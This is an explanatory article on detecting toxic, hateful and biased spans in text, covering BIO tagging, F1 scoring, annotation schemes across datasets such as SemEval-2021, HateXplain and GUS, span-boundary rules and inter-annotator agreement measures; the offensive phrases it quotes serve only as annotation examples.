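# Detecting Biased and Toxic Spans in Text: Annotation, Scoring and Benchmarks

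## What span detection asks for and how it differs from labelling a whole text

Span detection is a natural language processing task in which a system marks the words in a text that have some property. In content moderation and media research, these are usually toxic, hateful or biased words. The more common task, sentence-level classification, assigns one label to a whole sentence, post or document. Given an insulting comment, a classifier returns the label "toxic", while a span detector returns the words that make up the insult.

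The best-known version of the task is the toxic spans competition at SemEval, a recurring set of competitions in language processing. For *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) collected about 10,600 English comments that earlier raters had judged toxic and asked entrants to find the words that made them toxic. Ninety-one teams submitted valid predictions.

### What counts as toxic, hateful or biased

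"Toxic" is the broadest of the three words. Pavlopoulos and colleagues define a toxic post as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and can make other users want to leave the conversation. Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, uses nearly the same wording. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) uses "toxic" as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment.

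Hate speech is narrower than toxic language. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines it in the usual way, as communication that attacks or discriminates against people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or some other part of their identity. It therefore always has a target, whereas a toxic comment may be swearing aimed at no one. Calling a man an idiot is toxic, and it is also hateful if the reason is his religion.

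"Biased" has two meanings, depending on who built the dataset. Powers, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in NLP*, mean social bias, which they divide into generalizations, unfairness and stereotypes. In their example "All teenagers are lazy", "teenagers" is the generalization and "lazy" is the unfairness. Researchers who study news mean slanted word choice. In an example from Hinterreiter (2026), *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, all three annotators marked "Team Blue made a risky bet" as biased in a statement about abortion and the American midterm elections. Few people would call that phrase toxic. A biased sentence can even be complimentary. Powers and colleagues discuss one that praises a female chief executive for balancing work and family and adds that some people found this surprising.

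### One sentence, four answers

Take the sentence "That idiot is a piece of garbage." A sentence-level classifier has one thing to say about it: toxic.

A span detector has to locate the biased or toxic parts of a text. A span is an unbroken stretch of text, defined by its start and end. The example sentence has two toxic spans, "idiot" and "piece of garbage". A common way to mark spans is to tag each word B if it begins a span, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside all of them. These are called BIO tags. Another way is to use character offsets, which are positions in the text counted from zero. The "T" of "That" has offset 0, and the first "i" of "idiot" has offset 5. The table gives both the tags and the offsets.

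| Word | BIO tag | Character offsets |
|---|---|---|
| That | O | 0–3 |
| idiot | B | 5–9 |
| is | O | 11–12 |
| a | O | 14 |
| piece | B | 16–20 |
| of | I | 22–23 |
| garbage | I | 25–31 |
| . | O | 32 |

The answer as offsets is 5 to 9 and 16 to 31. The second range includes the two spaces inside "piece of garbage", which no word tag covers. The answer as a list of spans is "idiot" (5, 9) and "piece of garbage" (16, 31), each of which can also have a label for the kind of toxicity. Python and many other programming tools give the end of a range as the position of the first character after it, so the same spans become 5 to 10 and 16 to 32. Mixing the two conventions cuts the last letter off every span or adds an extra character, without any error message.

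The B tag is needed to separate spans that touch. If an annotator marks "stupid" and "idiot" in "stupid idiot" as two separate insults, the tags are B B, and if she marks the phrase as one insult, they are B I. Without a B tag, both would be tagged I I.

Tagging is more complicated for models because they process text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. If a model splits "garbage" into "garb" and "age", each piece needs a tag. A common solution, used by Powers and colleagues, is to give the first piece of a word that begins a span a B tag and every later piece an I tag. *MUTEX* (2026), a paper on toxic spans in Urdu, reports that most models for the task use BIO tagging in this way.

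### Precision, recall and F1

Both tasks use the same three scores, which are easiest to learn on whole posts. Suppose a classifier reads 100 posts, of which 40 are toxic. It flags 50, and 30 of those are toxic. That makes 30 true positives, 20 false positives (harmless posts it flagged) and 10 false negatives (toxic posts it missed).

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are right: 30 / 50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier found: 30 / 40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

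F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The same F1 score can be calculated directly from the counts, as 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 20 + 10). Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A classifier that flags only 4 posts, all of them correctly, has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. The formula does not include the 40 harmless posts that the first classifier correctly left unflagged.

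An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the positive cases are. Atil and colleagues ran Perspective on 982 texts, about 47% of them toxic, and it reached a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.59. Labelling every text toxic would have given a higher F1 of 0.64, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 1.0.

### What changes when the answer is a set of words

The first difference is the number of possible answers. A classifier picks one of two labels, while a span detector may mark any subset of the words, including none, so the seven-word example sentence allows 128 answers. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) gives the average comment length in the competition data as 35 words, and a comment of that length has more than 34 billion possible answers.

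Scoring spans also requires choosing what to count, whereas a classifier's label for each post is either right or wrong. Suppose a detector marks "idiot" and "garbage" in the example but leaves out "piece of". It has found two of the four toxic words, 12 of the 21 toxic characters, and one of the two spans in full. Recall is therefore 1/2 by words or whole spans and 12/21 by characters, and F1 also depends on the unit counted.

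Classes are also harder to balance in span detection than in whole-text labelling. Toxic posts are rare, but dataset builders can collect enough of them to balance a dataset, and 48% of the texts that Atil and colleagues had people label are toxic. They can't do the same for words, because people put insults among ordinary words. In the SemEval training data, the average post has 205 characters and 1.39 toxic spans of about 13 characters each, so roughly 9% of the text is toxic. In the test data, the share is nearer 4%. A detector that marks nothing would therefore be useless despite being right about more than 90% of characters. This is the main reason researchers report F1 for spans and seldom plain accuracy.

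Span detection also allows more kinds of error. A classifier can flag a harmless post or miss a toxic one. A span detector can make both mistakes, but it can also be partly right, for example by starting a span too late or ending it too early, merging two insults into one span, finding only one of two insults, or marking the wrong word in a toxic post. If the answer key has "idiot", whether "That idiot" counts as an error depends on the annotation rules, and reasonable people write different rules.

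### Why neither task settles the other

The SemEval organisers warned from the start against treating even a good span detector as a replacement for a classifier. A post can be toxic without containing a toxic span, and a harmless post can contain words that are toxic in other contexts.

Toxic texts with no marked span are fairly common. Of the 8,629 comments that Salemi and colleagues worked with, 528 have no marked span, although raters had judged every one of them toxic. Sometimes the hostility comes from sarcasm or insinuation rather than any particular word. The instructions also contributed, because Pavlopoulos and colleagues told raters to tick a box and highlight nothing if the whole comment deserved marking. In other posts, the raters may have disagreed about which words to mark. One test post, "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", has an empty answer key. Competitors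 found posts with empty keys very hard, and many of their systems marked spans in them anyway.

Any list of toxic words will include some that are harmless in other contexts. "Idiot" is an insult in the example sentence but harmless in "I felt like an idiot when I lost my keys." Atil and colleagues point to a swear word used to strengthen a compliment ("you are f\*\*\*ing beautiful"). *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of the comments that programmers write on each other's code, notes that "kill" is toxic in a threat but not everywhere; programmers routinely kill processes, for example. The competition data doesn't train a detector to make this distinction, because it contains only posts already judged toxic. A detector trained on that data alone needs a classifier to identify the toxic texts first, and the organisers suggested that future competitions ask systems both to classify each text and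 to find its toxic spans.

There is also some direct evidence that skill at one task does not carry over to the other. Atil and colleagues tested four large language models on both tasks. On whole texts, the models' F1 scores were nearly equal, from 0.76 to 0.78. On spans, they ranged from 0.33 to 0.65, and Llama 3.1 70B, which had been marginally the best on whole texts, scored lowest. Its drop from 0.78 to 0.33 is hard to interpret because one score counts texts and the other counts words. The differences between models are more informative, since the text scores did not predict the span scores. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

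### Who wants spans, and whether highlights help them

Researchers usually mention content moderators first among the people span detection could help. Platforms still relied heavily on moderators in 2024. Park and colleagues report that humans handled 99.75% of the more than two million hateful posts X removed that year. The SemEval organisers argued that highlighted spans would let a moderator quickly find the objectionable part of a long post and approve or overrule the system's decision. Salemi and colleagues add that a decision without highlighted spans gives moderators little to interpret.

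A separately trained span detector shows which words people tend to find toxic, but not why another classifier flagged the post, so a moderator who takes the highlights for the classifier's reasons may be misled. Extracting spans from the classifier itself is a different technique, with its own problems.

Evidence that highlighting helps moderators is thin, and it is stronger for speed than for accuracy. In the most relevant experiment, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with a general statement of the rule at issue, and a third with tagged spans that showed, for instance, who the target was and which words dehumanised them. The general statement made no difference. The tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average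 of about 18 seconds, with no measurable change in accuracy. Over a seven-hour day of judging, that is about half an hour. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. Afterwards, 84% said they preferred the tagged spans.

The tags in this experiment came from human annotators, and Calabrese and colleagues made sure that 80% of the explanations were correct, because the best model they could find produced such explanations with an F1 of only about 53%. The saving is therefore best read as roughly what a very good detector could achieve. The tags also named the role of each span, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the benefit came from knowing where the problem was and how much from knowing what it was.

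Highlights help less when the detector is poor. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 crowdworkers to predict how toxic other people would find a set of comments. They deliberately included many comments that their model got wrong, to see whether highlights would help people catch its mistakes. Highlights did not make workers more accurate. They were right 54% of the time without any help and 51% with highlighted words, a difference that could be chance. With highlights, they missed more toxic comments (the rate rose from 28% to 35%) but raised fewer false alarms. Carton and colleagues suspect that people read the highlighted words and skip the rest. The one clear benefit was that highlights removed the delay caused by showing workers the model's prediction. Highlights from a plain list of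 toxic words did about as well as those from the neural network.

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) had similar results in an experiment on other kinds of text. Good highlights shortened the work in most of its tests without making it more accurate, and bad ones could lower accuracy. Written explanations may help more with subtle cases. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues) showed crowdworkers a sentence stating the prejudice a post implied. Expert-written sentences improved results on hard toxic examples by 7.2%, and machine-written ones by 2.4%. Moderators who tried the tool in *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) said it helped them catch comments they would have missed, but the tool highlighted whole comments, and the study did not time the moderators' work.

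Some uses depend on the location of the words more than moderation does. An editor or auditor removing biased wording has to know which words to change, and Powers and colleagues' main complaint about sentence labels is that they don't show this. Rewriting systems also need to locate the words. In *AEGIS* (2026), a detector tags harmful spans as milder or harsher, and a language model uses the tags to rewrite the text. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) used span detectors to examine how well machines and people turn toxic posts into civil ones. *ToxiSpanSE* proposes a tool that would underline toxic wording while a reviewer types, as a spelling checker does.

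Marked spans can also help shield moderators. Park and colleagues hid the target of each hateful comment, reworded the offensive phrases, and let moderators click to see the original. Eighty volunteers acted as moderators. Accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, and recall rose slightly in the groups that saw reworded phrases. The volunteers described the tool as a buffer, but their measured mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's.

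Evidence that pointing out bias helps news readers recognize it has improved recently. *Enabling News Consumers to View and Understand Biased News Coverage* (2021) found only hints of an effect, none statistically significant. Hinterreiter later tested 214 Americans, some of whom read nine short statements with the biased words highlighted. Everyone then marked the biased words in six new statements without help. Recall was 0.37 among people who had seen highlights and 0.25 in the control group, while precision was slightly higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.77. Researchers had made the highlights by hand, and a gauge that showed only how much of each statement was biased raised F1 by the same amount. Readers' politics mattered more than either aid, and they were worst at spotting bias in statements that agreed with their own views.

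## Choosing the labels and the boundaries of a span

Building a dataset of annotated spans requires deciding which labels a span can have and where it should start and stop. These decisions affect what a detector learns and which of its predictions count as mistakes. Some dataset builders wrote explicit rules, and others left the choice to the annotators.

### One label for everything toxic

The SemEval competition data has the simplest scheme, a single label. Pavlopoulos and colleagues took the posts from the public archive of Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. A majority of at least three raters had judged about 30,000 of the archive's more than two million comments toxic. The organisers asked crowdworkers to highlight the word sequences responsible for the toxicity in comments from that group.

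The crowdworkers also had to label each span as an insult, a threat, an identity-based attack, profanity or obscenity, or some other kind of toxicity. The organisers asked for these labels mainly to make the crowdworkers think, and merged the five kinds into one for the competition. The answer key for each post is therefore a list of character offsets. For "Youre an idiot." (the missing apostrophe is in the original), the offsets run from 9 to 13, covering the word "idiot".

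A single label is quick to apply and gives a model many examples of its only class. But the class is less varied than the word "toxic" suggests. More than 6,000 of the 7,939 training posts contain insults, most of the marked spans are single words, and words like "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. A detector could score well by finding insults while missing most threats, and its score would not show this because the key merges all types of toxicity. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller release of 11,035 posts that keeps each rater's spans and the type of toxicity the rater chose, so researchers can use it to check for this problem.

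### Adding a reason and a target group

HateXplain is a set of English posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. According to *AEGIS*, three crowdworkers judged each post. They labelled it hate speech, offensive or normal, chose the kind of group it targeted (religion, gender, race, political or other), and highlighted the words that justified the label. The highlighted words are called a rationale, and the label they justify applies to the whole post.

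SemEval's raters received posts that others had already judged toxic, whereas HateXplain's annotators had to justify their own labels, which can change what they mark. If a post says only that women are gossips, an annotator who labels it offensive may mark only "gossips", while one who labels it hate speech has a reason to include "women", because the attack on a group is what makes it hate speech. HateXplain records target groups for the whole post, so if a post insults two groups, the annotations don't show which words attack which group.

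Datasets in other languages vary this scheme. K-HATERS grades Korean online comments as normal, offensive or one of two levels of hate, and its rationales cover both explicit and implicit hate. For *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026), annotators took Hindi, Telugu and English posts that already had hate labels and marked each word 1 if it indicated hate and 0 if it did not. One Hindi post translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The annotator marked the expression for feeling offended, the word for dogs and the word for barking. According to the paper, the first and last of these are very offensive in Hindi. This labeling is easier than BIO tagging, but two adjacent insults become a single run of 1s.

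*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) collected 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. Three native speakers decided whether each tweet was hateful, whether the hate was explicit or implicit, and which of seven categories the target belonged to. They also recorded whether the tweet named its target or only implied it, and marked the words that expressed the hate. PHATE, an older Persian dataset, gives the targets as free text. Free text can record a target that no list anticipated, but researchers must standardise the wording before counting targets or scoring predictions.

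### Linking each target to what is said about it

A richer scheme records linked sets of fields, or tuples, each of which ties a target to the words about it. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR-Hate*, set out two such schemes side by side. TBO, an English dataset of offensive language, records a target, an argument (the words that attack or describe the target) and whether the combination is harmful. Take the sentence "The mayor is a crook, but her deputy is honest." It has two tuples:

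- target "The mayor", argument "a crook", harmful
- target "her deputy", argument "honest", not harmful

A toxic spans key for the same sentence would probably contain only "crook". The tuples also show whom the sentence calls a crook, and that it does not attack the deputy.

STATE ToxiCN, a set of Chinese social media posts, adds a fourth field for the kind of group under attack, such as gender, region or race. If a post says that people from the north are lazy, the tuple has "people from the north" as target, "lazy" as argument, a hateful label and "region" as the group. The dataset has 9,533 tuples. About 3,500 of them are not hateful, and they matter because a system trained only on attacks could learn to treat every mention of a group as an attack. Another 854 tuples involve more than one group. Lyu and colleagues had to drop the group field to compare Chinese and English, since TBO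 has no equivalent.

Tuples take more work to annotate and allow more kinds of error. A system can find the right words but attach them to the wrong person, and its score then depends on how strictly the scorer matches tuples.

In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators read each comment in its Reddit thread. If they judge that it may be toxic, they write out what it implies and mark spans for the subject, any person or group the subject is compared with, and the content of the claim. They also classify the claim as being about a situation, a quality or a behaviour, and as positive or negative. The claim that Japanese people have a higher IQ gives a group a positive quality and contains no hostile word, but it is toxic under this scheme because experts do not believe it.

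### Marking bias

Early news bias datasets also used a single label. MBIC contains media statements annotated by crowdworkers, along with characteristics of the annotators. For BABE, experts decided whether each sentence from US news was biased and which words made it so. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) gives "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" as a neutral sentence and "Police crushed a mob after midnight" as a biased one. A BABE expert would probably mark "crushed" and "mob".

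Nbias, which covers news and tweets, treats the same task as BIO tagging with a single tag, BIAS. Powers and colleagues object that one tag hides what kind of bias a word carries, and their GUS dataset uses three tags. Annotators mark broad claims about a group as generalizations, harsh or unjust descriptions as unfairness, and multi-word statements that contain a stereotype as stereotypes.

Most of the text in GUS is synthetic. Mistral-7B, a language model, generated positive and negative statements and questions about groups defined by race, religion, age, disability and seven other characteristics. Powers and colleagues chose it partly because it had no built-in guardrails that might skew the statements. GPT-4o then proposed spans for each label, and five annotators with postgraduate backgrounds checked and corrected them. Generating the text gives even coverage of groups that news datasets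 rarely mention. But the annotators started from GPT-4o's spans, which may have influenced them, and Powers and colleagues accept that synthetic sentences differ from real ones. A detector trained on GUS may not work on BABE, or vice versa.

GUS lets one word belong to several spans. In "immigrants are job-stealers", the word "immigrants" is a generalization, "job-stealers" is unfair, and the whole statement is a stereotype. The group word therefore begins two spans, one of them one word long and the other three. Under the usual BIO rules, the tags are:

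| Word | Generalization | Unfairness | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| immigrants | B | O | B |
| are | O | O | I |
| job-stealers | O | B | I |

Ordinary BIO tagging allows one tag per token, so a token in both a generalization and a stereotype would lose one of those labels. A separate tag for every combination would work, but three labels with three possible tags each make 27 combinations, many of them rare. Powers and colleagues instead give each token six yes-or-no slots, a B and an I for each label. A token marked no in all six is outside every span.

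The paper prints this example differently. It gives "immigrants" an I for the stereotype, although its own rule requires a B, and it leaves "are" untagged. The mistake could matter because one of the paper's two ways of cleaning up tags changes any I without a B before it to O, which would delete the whole stereotype from the printed example. The mistake may be only in the paper's text, but anyone using the data should check whether any stereotype spans begin with an I.

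Overlapping tags still don't connect the spans. In "Teenagers are lazy and pensioners are grumpy", they can mark both groups and both unfair descriptions, but not which description applies to which group. Tuples record these pairings, and two tuples can share a target if a sentence makes two claims about one group.

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) classifies bias by its effect on readers. It defines nine types of "cognitive bias triggers", passages that exploit mental shortcuts. One type is repeating a claim until it feels true, and another is citing an authority's standing in place of evidence. Annotators mark a passage once for every trigger it contains, as in GUS. They can also link separate passages that form a single trigger, which repetition requires because no single passage contains it. The 50 articles have 592 spans but only 398 triggers.

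The table lists the datasets discussed so far. The figures for HateXplain, K-HATERS and STATE ToxiCN come from *AEGIS*, and the K-HATERS figure may cover only part of the original dataset. The figures for MBIC, BABE and Nbias come from Powers and colleagues, the TBO figure from Lyu and colleagues, and the PHATE figure from Bokaei and colleagues.

| Dataset | Text | Size | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
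| SemEval-2021 Toxic Spans | English comments | 10,629 posts | toxic characters |
| HateXplain | English posts from Twitter and Gab | about 20,000 posts | class, target group, rationale |
| K-HATERS | Korean online comments | 17,601 comments | intensity, target, rationale |
| X-MuTeST | Hindi and English tweets, Telugu YouTube comments | 6,004, 6,334 and 4,492 | a 0 or 1 for each word |
| PHATE | Persian tweets | 7,000 tweets | rationale, target in free text |
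| ParsHate | Persian tweets | 10,000 tweets, 31% hateful | explicit or implicit hate, target category, shortest span |
| TBO | English posts | 4,000 posts in the public release | target, argument, harmful or not |
| STATE ToxiCN | Chinese social media posts | 8,029 posts | target, argument, hateful or not, group |
| ToxiREX | Reddit comments in six languages | just under 3,000 marked by people, 125,000 by GPT-4o | implied claim, with spans for subject, comparison and content |
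| MBIC | media statements | 1,700 statements | biased words |
| BABE | US news sentences | 3,700 sentences | biased or not, biased words |
| Nbias | news and tweets | 3,700 texts | one BIAS tag |
| GUS | mostly synthetic English sentences | 3,739 sentences | three labels that can overlap |
| BAIT | English news articles | 50 articles | nine labels that can overlap |

### Where a span starts and stops

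In "That idiot is a piece of garbage", the second span could be "garbage" or "piece of garbage". SemEval's raters decided the length of spans themselves, so the boundaries in each post depend on what most of its raters preferred. Bokaei and colleagues told annotators to mark the shortest segment that justifies the label. Fettach and De Bie give the most exact rule, defining a span as the shortest unbroken fragment whose removal would eliminate the trigger. Under that rule, the second span in the example is "garbage", because "a piece of" is not an insult.

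A rule to mark the shortest possible span gives annotators the same instruction and keeps highlights small. This suits moderators, who only need to see where to look, but it suits rewriting less well, because a system that replaces only "garbage" in "a piece of garbage" has to work around the remaining words. Shortening can also change what a phrase means. "White trash" is one of the multi-word spans in the SemEval data, and reducing it to "trash" keeps the insult but removes the reference to a group.

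Even the shortest span can be long. BAIT's spans average 17 words, and its spans for declinism, the idea that things are getting worse, average 35, because the trigger is a claim that takes up most of a sentence. Span length also affects which processing steps are safe. *AEGIS* discards any predicted span shorter than two tokens as likely noise, but on SemEval's data that filter would delete every single-token insult.

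Powers and colleagues tell annotators to include quantifiers and intensifiers such as "all" and "always" when they help make the biased claim, and to leave out trailing punctuation unless it matters to the meaning, as with a quoted slur. In "All teenagers are lazy", "all" extends the claim to every teenager, but the paper tags only "teenagers" as the generalization. Articles and linking verbs usually add nothing, but leaving a small word out of the middle of a phrase splits the span. Without "of", "piece of garbage" becomes two spans. SemEval's organisers defined a toxic span as a sequence of words but recorded characters, so an annotated span can in principle start or stop in the middle of a word.

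Dataset builders disagree most about whether the target belongs in the span. In "That idiot is a piece of garbage", the choice makes little difference, because "idiot" is both the target and an insult. It matters more in a SemEval test post that calls someone "a paid liberal hack of stupidity", where the answer key marks only "stupidity". The Persian annotators recorded the target separately but still marked all of "beasts like Trump" in one tweet, since the insult is the comparison. Tuple schemes avoid the problem by giving the target its own field.

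GUS marks neutral group words such as "teenagers" and "immigrants" whenever they form part of a generalization. This helps auditors who want to know which groups a text makes claims about. However, a detector may learn to flag group names wherever they appear. Including enough harmless sentences about the same groups in the training data can counteract this. For moderation, separate marks for the target and the attack seem better, since moderators need both and can ignore either one.

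When a whole comment seemed toxic, SemEval's instructions let raters tick a box instead of marking all of it, and gave them a second box for comments that were not toxic. The competition key does not record which box a rater ticked, so an empty set of offsets can mean either that raters found nothing toxic or that they found the whole comment toxic. The 2022 release records the two boxes separately. Even with these instructions, 34 of its posts have keys that cover the entire text. Fourteen of these posts are a single word, and the others are very short.

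Marking a whole sentence is reasonable when the claim itself is the problem. GUS defines a stereotype as a statement of several words, so the span covers all of a short sentence such as "Women are gossips". Such a span is no more precise than a sentence label, though it would still help locate the stereotype in a long article. A separate label for the whole text, as in the 2022 release, records that judgement without making the annotator pick words or mark every character.

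### Hostility with no hostile word

Implied hostility is the hardest case for any boundary rule. One post in the 2022 release complains about Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture. The original raters judged it toxic, but the answer key contains no toxic spans for it. Leaving such posts unmarked avoids teaching a detector that an ordinary word like "culture" is toxic, but it also means the detector gets most of its positive examples from insults and swearing.

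Bokaei and colleagues require a span for implicit hate too. Annotators mark the shortest metaphor, sarcastic phrase or cultural reference that carries the hostility, or the shortest hostile clause if they can't isolate one. In a tweet about the politician Raisi, they marked "gives off a sense of killing", a Persian expression that implies menace. Some references make sense only to readers who know the background. For example, one tweet asks clerics what colour of rope they prefer, which is a call to hang them.

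These spans are longer than the explicit ones, covering 31% of a tweet's characters on average, compared with 17% for explicit spans. More than half are clauses of several words, and 43% contain a name, compared with 13% of explicit spans. Annotators also agreed less about where to mark them. An annotator has to recognize a historical allusion to mark it, and the three annotators did not all recognize the same ones.

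A span around a metaphor shows where the hostility is but does not explain it. The ToxiREX scheme explains it better because it adds a written implication that supplies what the words leave out. It is also the most expensive of these schemes, which is probably why ToxiREX used people for the test set and GPT-4o for the training set.

### How the definition changes what gets marked

Two datasets can use the same boundary rule and still mark different words, because they define the problem differently. The Persian guidelines class a tweet that calls one named man idiotic as offensive but not hateful, so annotators mark nothing in it, whereas "idiot" is one of the most frequent spans in the SemEval data. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used the words marked in HateXplain as a lookup list to find toxic spans in their own comments, and the results were only slightly better than random marking. They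 attributed this to toxicity being the broader category.

For bias, the problem arises even when researchers use the same term. A review of 115 media bias datasets by Wessel and colleagues found that most relied on varying and often unstated definitions. Wessel and colleagues later tested how differences in definition affect judgements. In their study, 354 Americans each read six news articles and rated how biased they were on a scale from 1 to 6. For "linguistic bias", participants received one of three definitions from the research literature. Each of the 300 articles in the study received ratings under every definition.

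| Definition of linguistic bias | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Loaded word choice | 3.77 |
| Grammar that hides or stresses who is responsible | 3.40 |
| Demeaning or stigmatizing labels for people | 2.97 |

A gap of 0.8 points on a six-point scale is large for a change that most published datasets would not report. Longer definitions with more examples made much less difference, raising ratings of linguistic bias from 3.24 to 3.50 with no clear effect on the other three kinds of bias in the study. The choice of definition also affected those three, but less, with the largest gaps about 0.3 points for gender bias and about 0.2 for political bias. Participants' own politics and attitudes to gender hardly affected the ratings. People given the same definition still often disagreed about an article, so these shifts in averages are a poor guide to any single text.

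The participants rated whole articles and did not mark spans, but the definitions make it fairly clear which words they would have marked. Someone looking for loaded word choice would mark "crushed" and "mob" in the police sentence. Someone looking for demeaning labels might mark only "mob", and someone looking for hidden responsibility would probably mark nothing, since the sentence says who acted. The hidden-responsibility definition applies to a sentence like "Disability benefits were cut by 8%", which leaves out the minister who cut them. An annotator could mark the verb, but no word in the sentence is slanted.

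Other definitions in the study leave even less to mark. One kind of gender bias is quoting only male experts, and one kind of context bias is omitting a relevant fact. A span dataset can't record either without a rule for marking something that isn't there. Fettach and De Bie therefore kept only biases that annotators can mark in the text. They excluded confirmation bias, for example, because it depends on what a reader already believes. As a result, a system can do well on a span benchmark and still miss every kind of bias that works by omission.

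Two teams can also label the same text differently because their definitions differ. BAIT's articles come from an earlier collection already labelled for persuasion techniques, including repetition. Among the 32 articles with any of those labels, every article labelled with repetition also had BAIT's trigger for repeated claims. But BAIT's annotators found that trigger in 16 more articles, because their definition includes claims restated in different words.

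Language models are more sensitive to the definition than people are. Wessel and colleagues gave the same definitions and articles to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For linguistic bias, the largest gap between two definitions was 1.47 points for GPT-4o, nearly twice the gap for people. The models' stated confidence barely changed when their ratings did. GPT-4o also proposed the initial annotations in GUS and labelled the whole ToxiREX training set. In datasets built this way, the definition in the prompt can influence the reference labels more than it would in a guide for human annotators, so builders should publish it and test at least one alternative.

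## Turning several annotators' marks into one answer key

Three people who annotate a text produce three sets of marks, but scoring requires a single answer key. Dataset builders usually write instructions, have several people mark each text independently, check how well those people agree, and then merge the marks by a rule such as majority voting. Sometimes they also ask a senior annotator to settle the remaining cases. The builders' choices at each step affect which words end up in the answer key.

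### Instructions and raters

For the SemEval data, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave crowdworkers two short paragraphs of instructions, screened candidates with quiz posts, and assigned seven raters to each post. Some posts ended up with fewer, down to three in the test data and two in the training data.

Atil and colleagues hired six students at $10 an hour to annotate TRuST and trained them in three rounds. The students marked spans last, when only three of them were still available. They also rechecked whether each text was toxic and voted again on labels they thought were wrong. Their instructions told them to think as a member of the targeted group would, but also to label a text non-toxic if it had an easily available harmless reading. These two rules can conflict, leaving each annotator to decide which to follow.

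Powers and colleagues put more work into training. Their five annotators for GUS spent two hours practising on 20 sentences, met every week to discuss unclear cases, and blindly re-annotated a tenth of their own work each week. Annotators first discussed their disagreements, and a senior adjudicator decided any that remained and recorded the reasons.

### How agreement on spans is measured

The usual starting point is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach by chance:

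kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The formula requires a fixed list of items that both raters judge. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that free span annotation has no such list, because each rater decides how many spans there are and where they lie. Pavlopoulos and colleagues got around this by treating every character as an item that a rater labels toxic or non-toxic.

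Suppose three raters mark "That idiot is a piece of garbage.", which has 33 characters:

- Rater A marks "idiot" and "piece of garbage" (21 characters).
- Rater B marks "idiot" and "garbage" (12 characters).
- Rater C marks only "garbage" (7 characters).

A and B both mark 12 characters and both leave 12 unmarked. The other 9, "piece of" and the space after it, are marked by A alone. Observed agreement is therefore 24 / 33 = 0.727. A marks 63.6% of the characters and B marks 36.4%. By chance, both would mark a character 0.636 × 0.364 = 23.1% of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.364 × 0.636 = 23.1% of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.463. The result is:

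kappa = (0.727 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.463) ≈ 0.49

The same calculation gives 0.27 for A and C and 0.64 for B and C. The agreement for this sentence is the average of the three pairs, 0.47. Pavlopoulos and colleagues computed such an average for each post and then averaged the results across posts.

Character kappa depends on the length of the text. If A and B made the same marks in a post of 205 characters, the average length in the SemEval training data, their kappa would be 0.71 instead of 0.49, because both would leave many more characters unmarked. Kappa is also 0 whenever one rater marks nothing, however little the other marks, and it is undefined when neither marks anything, because the formula divides zero by zero.

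Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement and can handle any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the disagreement between marks paired at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses the unit to compare and how to measure the distance between two answers. For GUS, Powers and colleagues used tokens as units and treated two labels as either the same or different. Atil and colleagues compared the whole set of marks that each rater made in a text, using a distance for sets called MASI. The calculation starts with the share of words marked by either rater that both marked. This share is multiplied by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they only overlap, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance is 1 minus the result.

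In the example, A marked four words and B marked two of the same four. They share half the words, and B's set lies inside A's, so the product is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the distance is 0.67. The distance is 0.83 for A and C and 0.67 for B and C, so the average is 0.72. If every text in a dataset had this average distance, and marks from different texts almost never matched, alpha would be about 0.28. The average character kappa for the same marks was 0.47.

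Gamma finds the best pairing of two raters' spans, adds up how far apart the paired spans are in position and label, and compares the total with what chance would produce. For A and C, it would pair "piece of garbage" with "garbage" and penalise A's unmatched "idiot". Unlike kappa, it can give credit to spans that lie close together without overlapping. Gamma is undefined when either rater marks nothing, so Kasner and colleagues report a separate score for those texts, 1 / (1 + the number of spans the other rater marked). That score is 1 if neither rater marks anything and 1/3 if one marks nothing and the other marks two spans.

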